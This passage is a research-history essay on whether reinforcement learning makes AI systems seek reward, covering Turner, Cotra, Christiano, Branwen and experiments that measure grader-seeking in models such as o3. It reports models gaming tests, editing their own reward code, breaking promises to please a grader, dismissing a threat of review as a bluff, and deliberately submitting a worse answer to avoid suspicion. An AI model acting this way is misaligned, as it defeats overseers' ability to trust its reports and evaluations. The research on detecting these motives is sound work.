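With a learning rate of 1, the push is about 25 when p is 0.5 and about 1 when p is 0.01. When p is 0 there is no push, so an agent that can hold p at zero is safe from a reward of any size.

One commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it must also be able to predict the reward, so any sensible planner would take the blueberry. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so. Another participant answered that a planner can foresee the consequences of an action and still choose by its learned value function, which need not agree with its predictions of reward. The first commenter replied that in efficient designs planning also trains the value function, which would soon reflect the high reward.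 Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment, and Turner later noted that the essay does not cover planners, which would include EfficientZero.

Someone else noticed that Byrnes's account conflicts with the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization. In the paper's grid example, an agent that wants to reach corner B goes to corner A during training so that training won't change its goal. By the same logic, an agent that loves raspberries should eat the blueberry so that it keeps loving raspberries, but in Byrnes's account it avoids the blueberry for that same purpose.

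Byrnes attributed the difference to how the system learns. He took the 2019 paper to be about model-free training with an update at the end of each episode, which works somewhat like evolution. An animal with a gene for wanting raspberries to be eaten should have as many descendants as it can, since they will carry the gene and eat raspberries too. Byrnes was thinking of an agent that learns continually, as a person does within one lifetime. A person who wants raspberries should avoid highly addictive drugs, which would make them stop caring about raspberries. Another participant said more generally that if training selects among whole policies, a policy preserves itself by collecting all the reward it can, whereas if training strengthens or weakens parts of a policy, the policy preserves its values by taking reward only for things it already values, even if it gets less reward overall.

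This matters for Turner's prediction because language-model training applies updates after batches of finished attempts. If those updates act on the whole policy, a model with some other goal has a reason to score as high as possible, and would behave in training just like a model whose goal is reward. The GRPO arithmetic doesn't settle whether they act this way, because the advantage weights the attempts but doesn't determine what the update changes in the network.

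Byrnes warned against taking any of this as reassurance. He was glad that an agent might permanently avoid wireheading, but "very unhappy" about agents locking in their values before the programmers get those values right.

### Cotra's training game

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* in the same month as Turner's essay. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it according to people's ratings. Alex comes to understand its situation well, including the people who rate it, and learns to do whatever they will rate highly. When the raters are biased or ignorant, Alex can get more reward by exploiting that than by being straightforward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

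In the sculpture room example, a robot playing the training game knows that the sculpture is not trash but throws it away to please the scorer. In appendices published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra adds that, besides raters' mistakes, security holes in the system that delivers the reward may select against straightforward honesty, because a model that exploits them can score higher than one that doesn't.

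She also writes there that she finds the optimistic view hard to accept, because anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best policy. She would feel better if researchers had correctly guessed such shortcomings many times.

Gradient descent certainly can miss high-reward policies. In a related discussion, one participant asked readers to imagine that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, could collect an enormous reward by performing 300 precise actions in a row. Even with only two choices at each step, random play would succeed about once in 10^90 tries, so training would never find the sequence. But this doesn't answer Cotra's argument, because Alex doesn't rely on random play and can work out from its situation what will please a rater. Her demand for a record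 of successful guesses about gradient descent is reasonable, though Turner could ask the same of her, since the claim that training does find the reward-seeking policy is also a guess.

Here are the grades for all five.

| Text | Definitional | Goal-specification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, section 18 (2019) | Stated | Stated | Implied for the systems of 2019 |
| Ngo, *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) | Stated | Stated | Silent |
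| Byrnes on brain-like AGI (2022) | Stated | Silent | Silent |
| Cotra (July 2022) | Implied | Silent | Contradicted |
| Christiano's comment on Turner's essay (2022) | Stated | Silent | Contradicted |

Christiano said his argument "isn't a theorem", so he accepts that training on reward need not produce a system that wants it. Cotra's grade is based on her remark about what would reassure her, because no evidence about gradient descent could reassure her if RL produced reward-seekers by definition. Her grade for the prediction depends on Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which considers only what an agent chooses. Her scenario also allows for a model that plays the training game to achieve some other goal, as the agent in the grid example does, and such a model would not contradict the prediction.

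Christiano could therefore have consistently said in 2022 that the definitional claim was not new to him and that he still expected reward-seekers. But he and Cotra could not truthfully have said "we always said this" about Turner's whole essay, because both were arguing against its main forecast. Christiano never claimed to have always agreed with the essay, and told Turner that he either disagreed with it or misunderstood it.

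### Ngo's question

Ngo thought Turner had overstated both his case and the number of people who needed to hear it, though Ngo said he had once made the mistake himself. Turner had declared that all reasoning based on reward optimization is suspect. Ngo suggested that Turner first try to read other people's arguments as consistent with his insight, and asked whether the essay "actually generate[s] specific disagreements" with Cotra's scenario.

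Turner said he had considered combing through Cotra's essay for disagreements, but had decided that offering people a new frame would make them less defensive than telling them what they had been doing wrong. Another participant, who was also used to explaining that reward may not be the optimization target, disagreed somewhat with Cotra "for similar reasons". This participant thought that the people who heard the explanation mostly understood the point but had not applied it to other parts of their reasoning.

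Turner and Cotra disagree about at least one specific case, a robot that already cares about doing its job. Turner's account implies that the robot would leave the sculpture alone, or avoid rooms that have one, because throwing it away for a point would train it to care about points. Cotra's implies that the robot would throw the sculpture away whether it wants points or something else, since training would change it if it scored low. Researchers could test this by giving a model with a known goal tasks in which a flawed score conflicts with that goal.

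Ngo also objected to Turner's remark that reward does not "magically" produce thoughts about reward. He replied that any sufficiently intelligent policy will have the concept of reward, because it will understand machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed and changed "magically" to "automatically". Ngo then argued that if everyone accepts that systems will come to value reward as a means, that is some reason to think they could come to value it for its own sake, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways. He doubted that the line between them is sharp even in people.

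Turner initially thought he had more success finding errors outside alignment. He told Ngo that if RL professionals understood his point, some of them would have objected to *Reward is enough*, but he had searched for 15 minutes and found nobody who did. Ngo answered that reward can be enough to drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained system is pursuing it, just as a biologist can say that evolution optimizes for fitness without thinking that animals do. Turner went back to the paper and found that he had misread part of it. He provisionally withdrew the comment and told Ngo that he had not been putting enough effort into reading other people favourably, though he still believed that the paper had missed the key points.

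## Have trained systems turned out to seek reward?

Turner, Cotra and Christiano were all making forecasts in 2022. By late 2025, language models trained with RL were known for reward hacking, and people kept asking Turner whether this proved him wrong. In December 2025 he answered that it did not, but he withdrew one of his arguments and said he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he used to. Researchers have since tested for reward-seeking directly.

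### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner blames the term, because the definition Amodei and colleagues gave it in 2016 covers two different things. One is specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code or, in the cleaning robot's case, sweeping trash under the rug. The other is *reward optimization*, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. The robot does this when it presses its own button, and a program could do it by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store. Turner says the behavior people have seen in language models is "basically pure specification gaming".

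He drafted a post conceding that some of his empirical predictions were wrong, but then remembered that those predictions had never covered specification gaming. He thinks hardly anyone would have seen a conflict with his essay if people had complained that models "game specifications".

The distinction is sound, but Turner applies it too confidently. He counts a system as a reward optimizer if it chooses actions because they maximize reward, even if it never tampers with anything, and he says that nobody knows how to test reliably why a system chose an action. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well. It may be repeating what it has read about AIs, or it may want reward for itself or as a means to something else. A model that hard-codes test answers could have any of these motives. Turner can therefore say that nobody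 has demonstrated reward optimization, but not that almost none of the observed behaviour is reward optimization.

### Eight trials in 33,000

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery, and then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its reward. Turner reports that the model edited the code in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was clearly broken, and he says his essay predicted this. Denison and colleagues emphasized that the model did this at all, because they had not trained it on that last step.

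A model that mainly wanted reward and understood the code would have edited it almost every time, so the result is evidence against reward being this model's main goal. It is weaker evidence about what more training would do, because the rate of eight in 33,000, or about one in 4,100, is not low enough to keep RL from finding the behaviour. At that rate, 10,000 training attempts would have about a 91% chance of including at least one successful edit, which training would then reinforce. For the robot with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its button, the probability was 1%.

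The experiment also tested only tampering. As Turner acknowledges, it can't show whether a model would choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward.

### What Turner withdrew and what he predicts

In 2022, Turner argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started pursuing it early in RL, and that the system would not yet know about reward at that point. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. He no longer endorses this argument for language models, because they know what reward is before RL begins, so RL can strengthen their existing thoughts about it. He says he missed this because he was used to thinking about robots and did not yet deeply understand language models.

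He gives two other reasons for raising his estimate. A model may have read that smart AIs always pursue reward, come to see itself as a smart AI, and so pursue reward too. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Researchers at Anthropic have built something close to this. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model went on to exploit the other five.

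Turner still predicts that RL will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer. He set out conditions that would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about an RL-trained system that meets all of these:

- When it has to choose between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward over 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
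- The behaviour came from standard RL, and nobody instructed the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

His second prediction adds a test meant to rule out a model that is only acting out what it has read. The prediction would fail if the result also held for a model that had seen no text about AI, if it persisted after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs were removed, or if a credible analysis traced it to RL alone.

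The third condition makes the first prediction much harder to refute than Turner's 2022 claim, which defined a reward optimizer only by what the agent chooses. A robot that always threw out the paper sculpture to get reward from a mistaken scorer, and chose reward in every other case where it conflicted with the task, would meet the 2022 definition but not the 2025 conditions, because it does not interfere with the scorer.

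### Branwen's case for reward as the target

Gwern Branwen thinks Turner's essay was about an irrelevant class of algorithms. His first argument concerns AlphaZero, whose search relies on a neural network's ratings of positions. Branwen argues that as the search grows, more lines of play reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the network's guess. He concludes that only the true reward matters in the limit, and he regards the network as a kind of cache that saves the search some work. As evidence he cites programs that give up territory when they are ahead, because they are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin. A program that had learned to pursue captured pieces would not do this.

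Turner agrees that a system that searches all the way to the reward is optimizing for reward. But he argues that AlphaZero is not such a system, because most of its skill comes from its learned ratings, which could track winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger".

AlphaZero is far from the limit Branwen describes. A game with 30 legal moves per turn that lasts 80 turns has about 10^118 possible lines, so outside the endgame the program has to rely on its ratings. But training keeps correcting the ratings against real results, and Branwen is right that this pulls the program towards winning. His example can't show that AlphaZero wants its reward signal, though, because in a board game a win and the reward for it always come together. AlphaZero's model of the world contains a board and pieces but no reward counter that it could tamper with.

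Branwen's other argument addresses policy-gradient methods directly. Suppose a machine has two levers, and REINFORCE trains a simple network to pull the left one because it gives more reward. If training stops and somebody swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one. But suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the levers swap from time to time during training. Then, even with its parameters fixed, it will change levers after a few failures, because it has learned to infer from its rewards which lever is better.

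Suppose, for example, that the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that there is a 1 in 500 chance that someone has just swapped them. The bad lever is four times as likely to give no reward, so each failure on the lever that had been good multiplies the odds of a swap by four.

| Failures in a row | Probability that the levers have swapped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
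| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 67% |

The network should change levers after the fifth failure. REINFORCE doesn't reason this way, but it can produce a network that behaves as if the network does. Branwen concludes that nobody can infer from how a training algorithm works that the systems it produces won't pursue reward.

This is a good objection to the prediction, because Turner relied on how policy-gradient updates work. It doesn't contradict the definitional claim, since the same algorithm also produced the network that kept pulling the left lever. Branwen says the outcome depends on details such as the environment, the data and computing power. His example also needs a system that sees its rewards, and the reward is again the whole task.

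He goes further with language models. Pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who plan, so he thinks a model such as Claude is a planner and will pursue reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough. Another commenter replied that, as a human, they would not leave their family for an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies endless pleasant experiences.

In a simpler case of searching for reward, developers can have a language model write several answers and then return the one that a reward model rates highest. As a commenter pointed out, this procedure optimizes for reward, but only because a programmer added the search. It doesn't show whether the language model itself seeks reward.

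### Which motives score equally well

If policy-gradient training can produce both reward-seekers and other kinds of system, the next question is which kind it favours. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, address it in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They describe an AI as a mixture of motives, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. Three kinds of AI can reach the maximum score, and the cleaning robot could be any of them:

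- A *reward-seeker* does whatever it expects to earn reward.
- A *schemer* wants something else, such as a world full of paperclips, and scores well so that it will still have influence after training.
- A *kludge* has many narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. It might like full bins, straight cushions and, in one scorer's rooms, the removal of paper sculptures.

The kludge resembles what shard theory predicts. Christiano argued in 2022 that if the scoring contains mistakes, a system that simply wants what its makers want earns less reward than one that seeks reward. This doesn't give the reward-seeker an advantage over the kludge or the schemer, because all three earn the same reward.

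The outcome then depends on which motives training finds more easily. Mallen and Shlegeris think a kludge does poorly in new environments where it has no suitable motive yet, and each such failure strengthens a general motive such as reward-seeking. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, though, and a kludge could cover all of them. Reasoning about long-term plans takes extra time, which counts against schemers, but there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers because almost any long-term goal would do. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that many current models probably never try some ways of cheating during RL that would have earned more reward. They therefore expect AIs to fall short of the best possible score, and treat high reward as an important influence on which motives develop but not the only one.

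A later toy model shows how the number of training environments could matter. In March 2026 an alignment researcher proposed treating each attempt as either reward-seeking or not. If p is the chance of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward when the system seeks reward, and L is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment, then:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

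Training can raise the expected reward by increasing p or by improving L. As an invented example, let p be 1%, S be 0.9 and L be 0.5. If a separate logit controls each, as in the worked example with actions A and B, the push on p is p × (1 − p) × (S − L), or about 0.004, and the push on L is (1 − p) × L × (1 − L), or about 0.25. So L improves much faster, and once it reaches S, training no longer favours reward-seeking.

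Suppose the system now trains in 100 environments, and what it learns about seeking reward in one carries over fully to the others, while the specific skills do not carry over at all. The push on p becomes about 0.4, and reward-seeking can grow before the local skills make it unnecessary. In the researcher's simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to win when it was rarer at the start. These results depend on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over better than other skills, which nobody has measured in a real training run. The researcher says not to take the details too seriously.

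Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests that reward-seeking may be one of several general motives that score well in training for the same reasons. An AI might instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it whatever its reward. An AI with either motive would look like a reward-seeker in most tests, but Turner's prediction could still be correct about it. Redwood Research later noted in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the original account leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

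### Asking a model to choose between its grader and its maker

Motives that score equally well in training can be told apart only in situations where they would lead to different actions. The best attempt so far to do this is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

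The researchers changed the model's beliefs about its grader's preferences by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described those preferences as fact. They used this method because models often recognize a direct statement of the grader's preferences as a test. The documents never showed how an AI responds to those preferences.

They also had to deal with models that infer one party's wishes from another's. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, it may assume that users like them too and start using them to please the users. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is:

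grader gap = share of double quotes in the first copy − share of double quotes in the second copy

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the leadership, and near zero if it ignores both.

They checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three of the four sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that model was trained too weakly, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader.

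They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during RL, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other party was the leadership, users or an invented EU law. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. This is good evidence that RL made the model more attentive to its grader in particular.

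The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
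|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference about doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as it did when the grader rewarded finishing. A natural explanation is that it had already assumed the grader rewarded finishing. In the 9% case, it usually kept its promise even though, according to the documents, the leadership preferred a finished task, so it followed the grader even when this made it more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

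They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On one coding-style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. Turner is right that specification gaming is different from reward optimization, but here training in specification gaming increased something much closer to reward optimization.

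### Is this what Turner said would not happen?

Højmark and colleagues' definition requires that a model represent its grader, which Turner's does not. Unlike Turner, they don't require that the model give up the task for reward. In the promise test the model gave up its honesty to finish the task, and in the coding tests it could finish the task with either kind of quotation mark. A large grader gap therefore doesn't meet Turner's definition by itself.

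A smaller test comes closer to showing reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the study for OpenAI's blog, describes a user who asks for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The late version of o3 answered 4, so it chose what it took to be the reward over the task.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test, in which the hint pointed to odd numbers. The model followed the hint more often late in RL than early. It followed it when the label was "reward", "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever number stood out. Towards the end of RL it sometimes followed the hint even after being told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these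 cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. The finished o3, after safety training, followed the hint less often.

The numbers in this test are trivial, and a model might take the hint as part of the puzzle. Even so, the test shows a model ignoring a plain request to pursue a supposed reward. It is the best evidence so far against Turner's prediction as he worded it in 2022.

The motive remains unclear. One participant in a discussion of the test argued that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would take such obvious bait, because a schemer would avoid revealing itself. The researcher who answered doubted this, since a schemer could reasonably expect that nobody would retrain it heavily over a toy problem. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the Apollo researchers, says that current models probably please their graders without ulterior motives,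 but that all the results in the researchers' paper also fit a model that does so for some further goal. It suggests changing what a model believes about the power its graders have over its future. A schemer should stop pleasing graders that have no such power, while a model that values approval for its own sake would continue.

The method has other weaknesses. It was tested mostly on short programming tasks and in a single training run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the results were reliable. When they used invented documents to teach Kimi K2.5 that a high test score would lead developers to erase some of its abilities, the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened and did badly because it thought it was no longer smart enough.

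### Signs of attention to the grader in newer models

Evidence from other laboratories is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that an internal monitor at Anthropic detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it score well.

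Such a representation does not have to be a goal, since an honest student also benefits from knowing how an exam is marked. A case from Claude Mythos is more worrying. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reward-seeker that expects a penalty for cheating could behave this way, but so could a model trying to avoid scrutiny for some other reason.

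METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported the results in June 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, misalignment in current models "increasingly resembles" the pursuit of good results in training and evaluations, though it is still somewhat incoherent.

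### What the evidence does to the three claims

The definitional claim clearly still holds. RL made the late version of o3 much more responsive to its grader than the early one, and had a far smaller effect on Kimi K2.5 than on gpt-oss-120b. If training on reward made a system want reward by definition, the size of the effect would not vary like this. Turner also says the claim would hold even if RL one day produced a reward optimizer.

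The evidence on the goal-specification claim is mixed. In its favour, developers can change what a given reward teaches. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that an unintended way of scoring well is allowed. The reward stays the same, but the model is less likely to learn that it should defy its developers' wishes. This fits better with the view that the reward function is a tool whose effect depends on how people use it than with the view that it states a goal that training copies into the system. But Turner had also told researchers to stop worrying about which objectives would be safe to maximize. With a model like the late o3, they have to worry about this again, because what the grader rewards predicts the model's behaviour better than what its developers want.

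The prediction has weakened the most. Nobody has published a result that meets Turner's 2025 conditions, since none of these models has reliably given up a range of tasks to seize control of its reward. His second prediction is further from failing, because the models in these experiments had all been trained on text about AI before RL began. But in 2022 Cotra and Christiano forecast that a model would work out what its scorer will reward and do that instead of what its developers want. This behaviour has appeared in a commercial training run and became stronger as the run went on. It is still unknown whether such models want reward for its own sake.

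## How have researchers described their own past views?

In December 2025, Turner publicly withdrew one of his arguments and explained why he had got it wrong. He had earlier suspected others of changing their positions quietly. In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, added "to stave off revisionism", he insists that people really did worry that scaling up networks would lead to disaster, and denies that they had "always known" that the danger lay elsewhere, for example in training models to compete against themselves.

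A concession is unacknowledged only if someone changed position and did not say so. Several people in this dispute did say so.

### People who say they changed their minds

Ngo told Turner in 2022 that "past Richard" was among the people who had reasoned mistakenly from reward. He said he had tried to explain his change of mind in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a 2020 text that supports his account. Ngo then described a further change. He still accepted that, in theory, the aim is to build good thinking inside the agent, but he had come to find this misleading in practice, because gradually improving the reward function is a very good way to do that and researchers have few others.

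Järviniemi also said he had made the mistake. Hubinger, while defending the 2019 paper, granted that many alignment researchers "used to be making this mistake", but did not say whether he had been one of them.

Turner has admitted his mistake most fully. Throughout his PhD on RL theory, he believed that RL produces reward maximizers, and he says this idea misdirected thousands of hours of his work. He now jokes that he is "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing two of his own papers on power-seeking as proof. He says he had to rethink much of his view of alignment from scratch.

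Two dated sources support Turner. *Reward is not the optimization target* opens by thanking Pope for conversations that challenged Turner's "implicit assumptions about alignment", so he was already describing a change of mind in July 2022. In an interview with the alignment podcast AXRP (2021), recorded about ten months before the essay came out, he called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from a very powerful AI. This sounds like the later essay, but he gave a different reason. He said that an AI trying to maximize at the level of outcomes surveys everything it could bring about and works out which outcome is best. For this he relied on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, one of the two papers he now jokes about.

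In 2021 Turner already disliked the plan of building a maximizer, but because he thought one would be dangerous. In 2022 he objected that training would probably not produce one. The interview therefore fits his memory of having reasoned about optimal policies, though it also shows that his advice to stop searching for safe objectives had earlier roots than the essay suggests. He mentioned inner alignment in the same answer, so he knew the 2019 paper's vocabulary before he had the insight that its authors say the paper contained.

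Turner's admission is good evidence of his own past views but weaker evidence of the field's, although he often generalizes from himself to others. Someone who has recently corrected a mistake is likely to notice it in other people, and may also see it where they have only phrased something loosely.

### What Pope and Chan remember

Pope wrote in 2024, in the discussion below Turner's memo, that he had never encountered the reinforcement reading of RL in alignment writing until he came up with it himself. He had realized that in a batch of attempts, the rewards are the weights in a sum. He called it a "major blackpill" (a cause for despair) that a community that prides itself on using evidence well had missed something so simple.

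The two-action policy from the worked example shows what he meant. Suppose it draws A once and gets a reward of 2, then draws B once and gets a reward of 1. With both probabilities at 0.5, making A more likely means moving the numbers a and b by (0.5, −0.5), and making B more likely means moving them by (−0.5, 0.5). If training adds up both attempts before it changes anything, the update at a learning rate of 1 is:

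2 × (0.5, −0.5) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

The chance of A rises to 0.73. Both attempts earned reward, but A's counted for twice as much.

Lawrence Chan disputed that the community had missed this. He said that since 2016 he had heard people in person describe policy gradients as "upweighting" attempts with positive reward, which is Pope's sum in words. He remembered somebody, perhaps Christiano, showing him a picture of it in 2016 or 2017. He also thought it unlikely that the PhD students he knew between 2017 and 2021 at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, had missed it, since many had taken Berkeley's deep RL classes and most had written RL algorithms from scratch.

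The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Pope was describing what people wrote and Chan was describing conversations and classes. Pope later added that he had found a somewhat similar description by Branwen. Chan could not find the picture he remembered, so he redrew it from memory, and the one document he offered, a set of teaching slides, dates from 2022 or 2023. His argument about the students is better evidence than the picture, because implementing REINFORCE requires writing the line that multiplies by the reward. But his testimony doesn't cover the years in which Dewey and Bostrom wrote the passages Turner criticizes, because he said he was not around between 2010 and 2015.

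A person can also know the formula without accepting any of the three claims. The formula describes how an update changes the policy, but it doesn't settle whether many such updates produce a policy that wants reward. Christiano, who certainly knew the formula, expected that they often would. Chan agreed that there had been "substantial confusion" in the community and denied only that ignorance of the formula had caused it.

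Turner answered with Yudkowsky's example of an economist with a PhD who buys a lottery ticket every week, which raises the question of whether the economist really understands expected value or has only learned the algebra. Similarly, Turner wrote, Bengio could certainly explain policy gradients but still says that RL trains reward maximizers. Turner thought alignment theorists would not have been tempted by these mistakes if they had felt the point "deep within their bones".

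This standard is hard to meet and harder to check. Another participant asked how "Alice is confused about X" differs from "Alice disagrees with me about X", and complained that the first wording pushes onlookers to assume Turner is right. Someone replied that Turner probably says "confused" when he recognizes an error that others have admitted to after talking with him. That may be true, but outsiders can't see those conversations either.

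The same thread contains a real disagreement. Turner had listed *debate*, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, among the methods that assume an AI is motivated by its training signal. A reader doubted this and asked the researchers Geoffrey Irving and Christiano to settle it. One person replied, acknowledging that modelling agents "as being optimized to increase their reward" was what motivated debate. This person thought an agent optimized to increase reward differed only in ability from one motivated to do so, because a strong enough agent does better if it learns to adapt its behaviour to get more reward. They openly held the view that Turner calls a mistake, so they had nothing to concede.

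### Why people who knew the formula still talked about maximizers

Chan remembered several reasons that people gave him in 2017 and 2018 for treating RL's products as agents that maximize reward.

The main reason Chan heard from people at MIRI for studying optimal agents was that they would be badly confused if they could not reason even about those, so they should solve that case first. The best possible policy is also often easier to reason about than a partly trained one. Much of the community wanted to clear up philosophical questions and knew little machine learning, and Chan thinks many people slid from treating optimal agents as "the thing we're studying" to treating them as "the thing we care about".

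Others thought that optimal agents were a better guide to powerful future AI than the weak systems of the day. Chan says this view has become increasingly tenuous since OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. It was reasonable when the alternative was to extrapolate from programs that played simple video games.

The algorithms of the time also contributed to that view. Chan recalls that the most celebrated results of the mid-2010s were DQN and the AlphaGo family, whose policies include a search for the actions that score highest on a learned objective. Many people expected future AI to plan with a model of the world. Chan thinks they were wrong, because almost everyone who trains leading language models with RL uses a form of policy gradient, but he finds their expectation very understandable. His point helps Bostrom's defenders, though it does not excuse a claim about every reinforcement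 learner.

Chan says that many pioneers of RL reasoned about their algorithms in this way, probably because the field has roots in control theory. A thermostat-like controller is well described as choosing the path with the lowest cost, but a simple RL policy is not. People also lose track of the differences between "optimizing for", "optimized for" and "optimal for" in conversation.

Chan reasoned that if the mistake did not come from ignorance of the formula, teaching people the formula would not correct it. He thought it would help more to explain why reasoning about AGI as an "optimal" agent is misleading. He also warned that someone with a shallow grasp of the formula may make the opposite error and conclude that upweighting attempts can never produce an intelligent system that pursues goals. He said that many machine learning academics had concluded this.

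### What memory can establish

Chan may have learned the sum from Christiano. Around the same time, in 2017, Christiano and his co-authors wrote in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" that in traditional RL "the agent's goal would be to maximize the discounted sum of rewards". If Chan's memory is right, Christiano used the standard phrase in print even though he could explain the mechanism correctly. The phrase therefore doesn't prove that its author misunderstood the mechanism, though a memory of the correct explanation doesn't prove that it guided what the author wrote.

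Researchers' recollections of never having seen an argument deserve particular caution because, unlike a citation to a specific page, they depend on what the person happened to read. Pope had never seen the point in alignment writing, although Drexler had put it in a section title in 2019.

People also change how they remember other people's views. Turner's accusation against *AGI Ruin* grew stronger between 2023 and 2025, although the text and its date were available the whole time.

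### Did Hubinger always count parameters?

A second dispute about the past began in February 2024. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked an argument from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while a system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to find one.

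Turner quoted their reply from a draft. They argued that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always memorize their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more functions fit the examples and fail on new ones than fit the examples and generalize. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. The network generalized even though, of all the functions that get the training problems right, the share that also get most of the new problems right is too small to compute with standard high-precision tools.

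The draft concluded that such arguments mistakenly rely on counting *functions*, meaning ways of matching inputs to outputs. Training moves through settings of a network's parameters, and some functions correspond to many more settings than others. Suppose that 100 functions fit the training data and 99 of them are schemers. Counting functions puts the chance of scheming at 99%. But if 1,000 settings produce the honest function and only one produces each schemer, counting settings puts the chance of honesty at about 91%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

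In the comments, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own arguments for scheming had "always" been about parameter settings or the Solomonoff prior, the rule by which AIXI gives shorter programs more weight. He said the overfitting argument wrongly treats a straight line as a single possibility. Many programs draw the same line, since adding comments to the shortest one produces more of them, so simple functions get a large share of the total.

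Turner did not believe Hubinger. He could not see how Hubinger's arguments could have been about the space of parameters, since Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands that space well enough to make such arguments effectively. If the arguments had been about the Solomonoff prior, Turner thought they were irrelevant to neural networks and even weaker than arguments based on counting functions. He considered the case closed until somebody shared a valid version.

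Hubinger's statement was about history. The weakness of a count over parameters is no evidence that he was counting something else, because people often make arguments they lack the knowledge to support.

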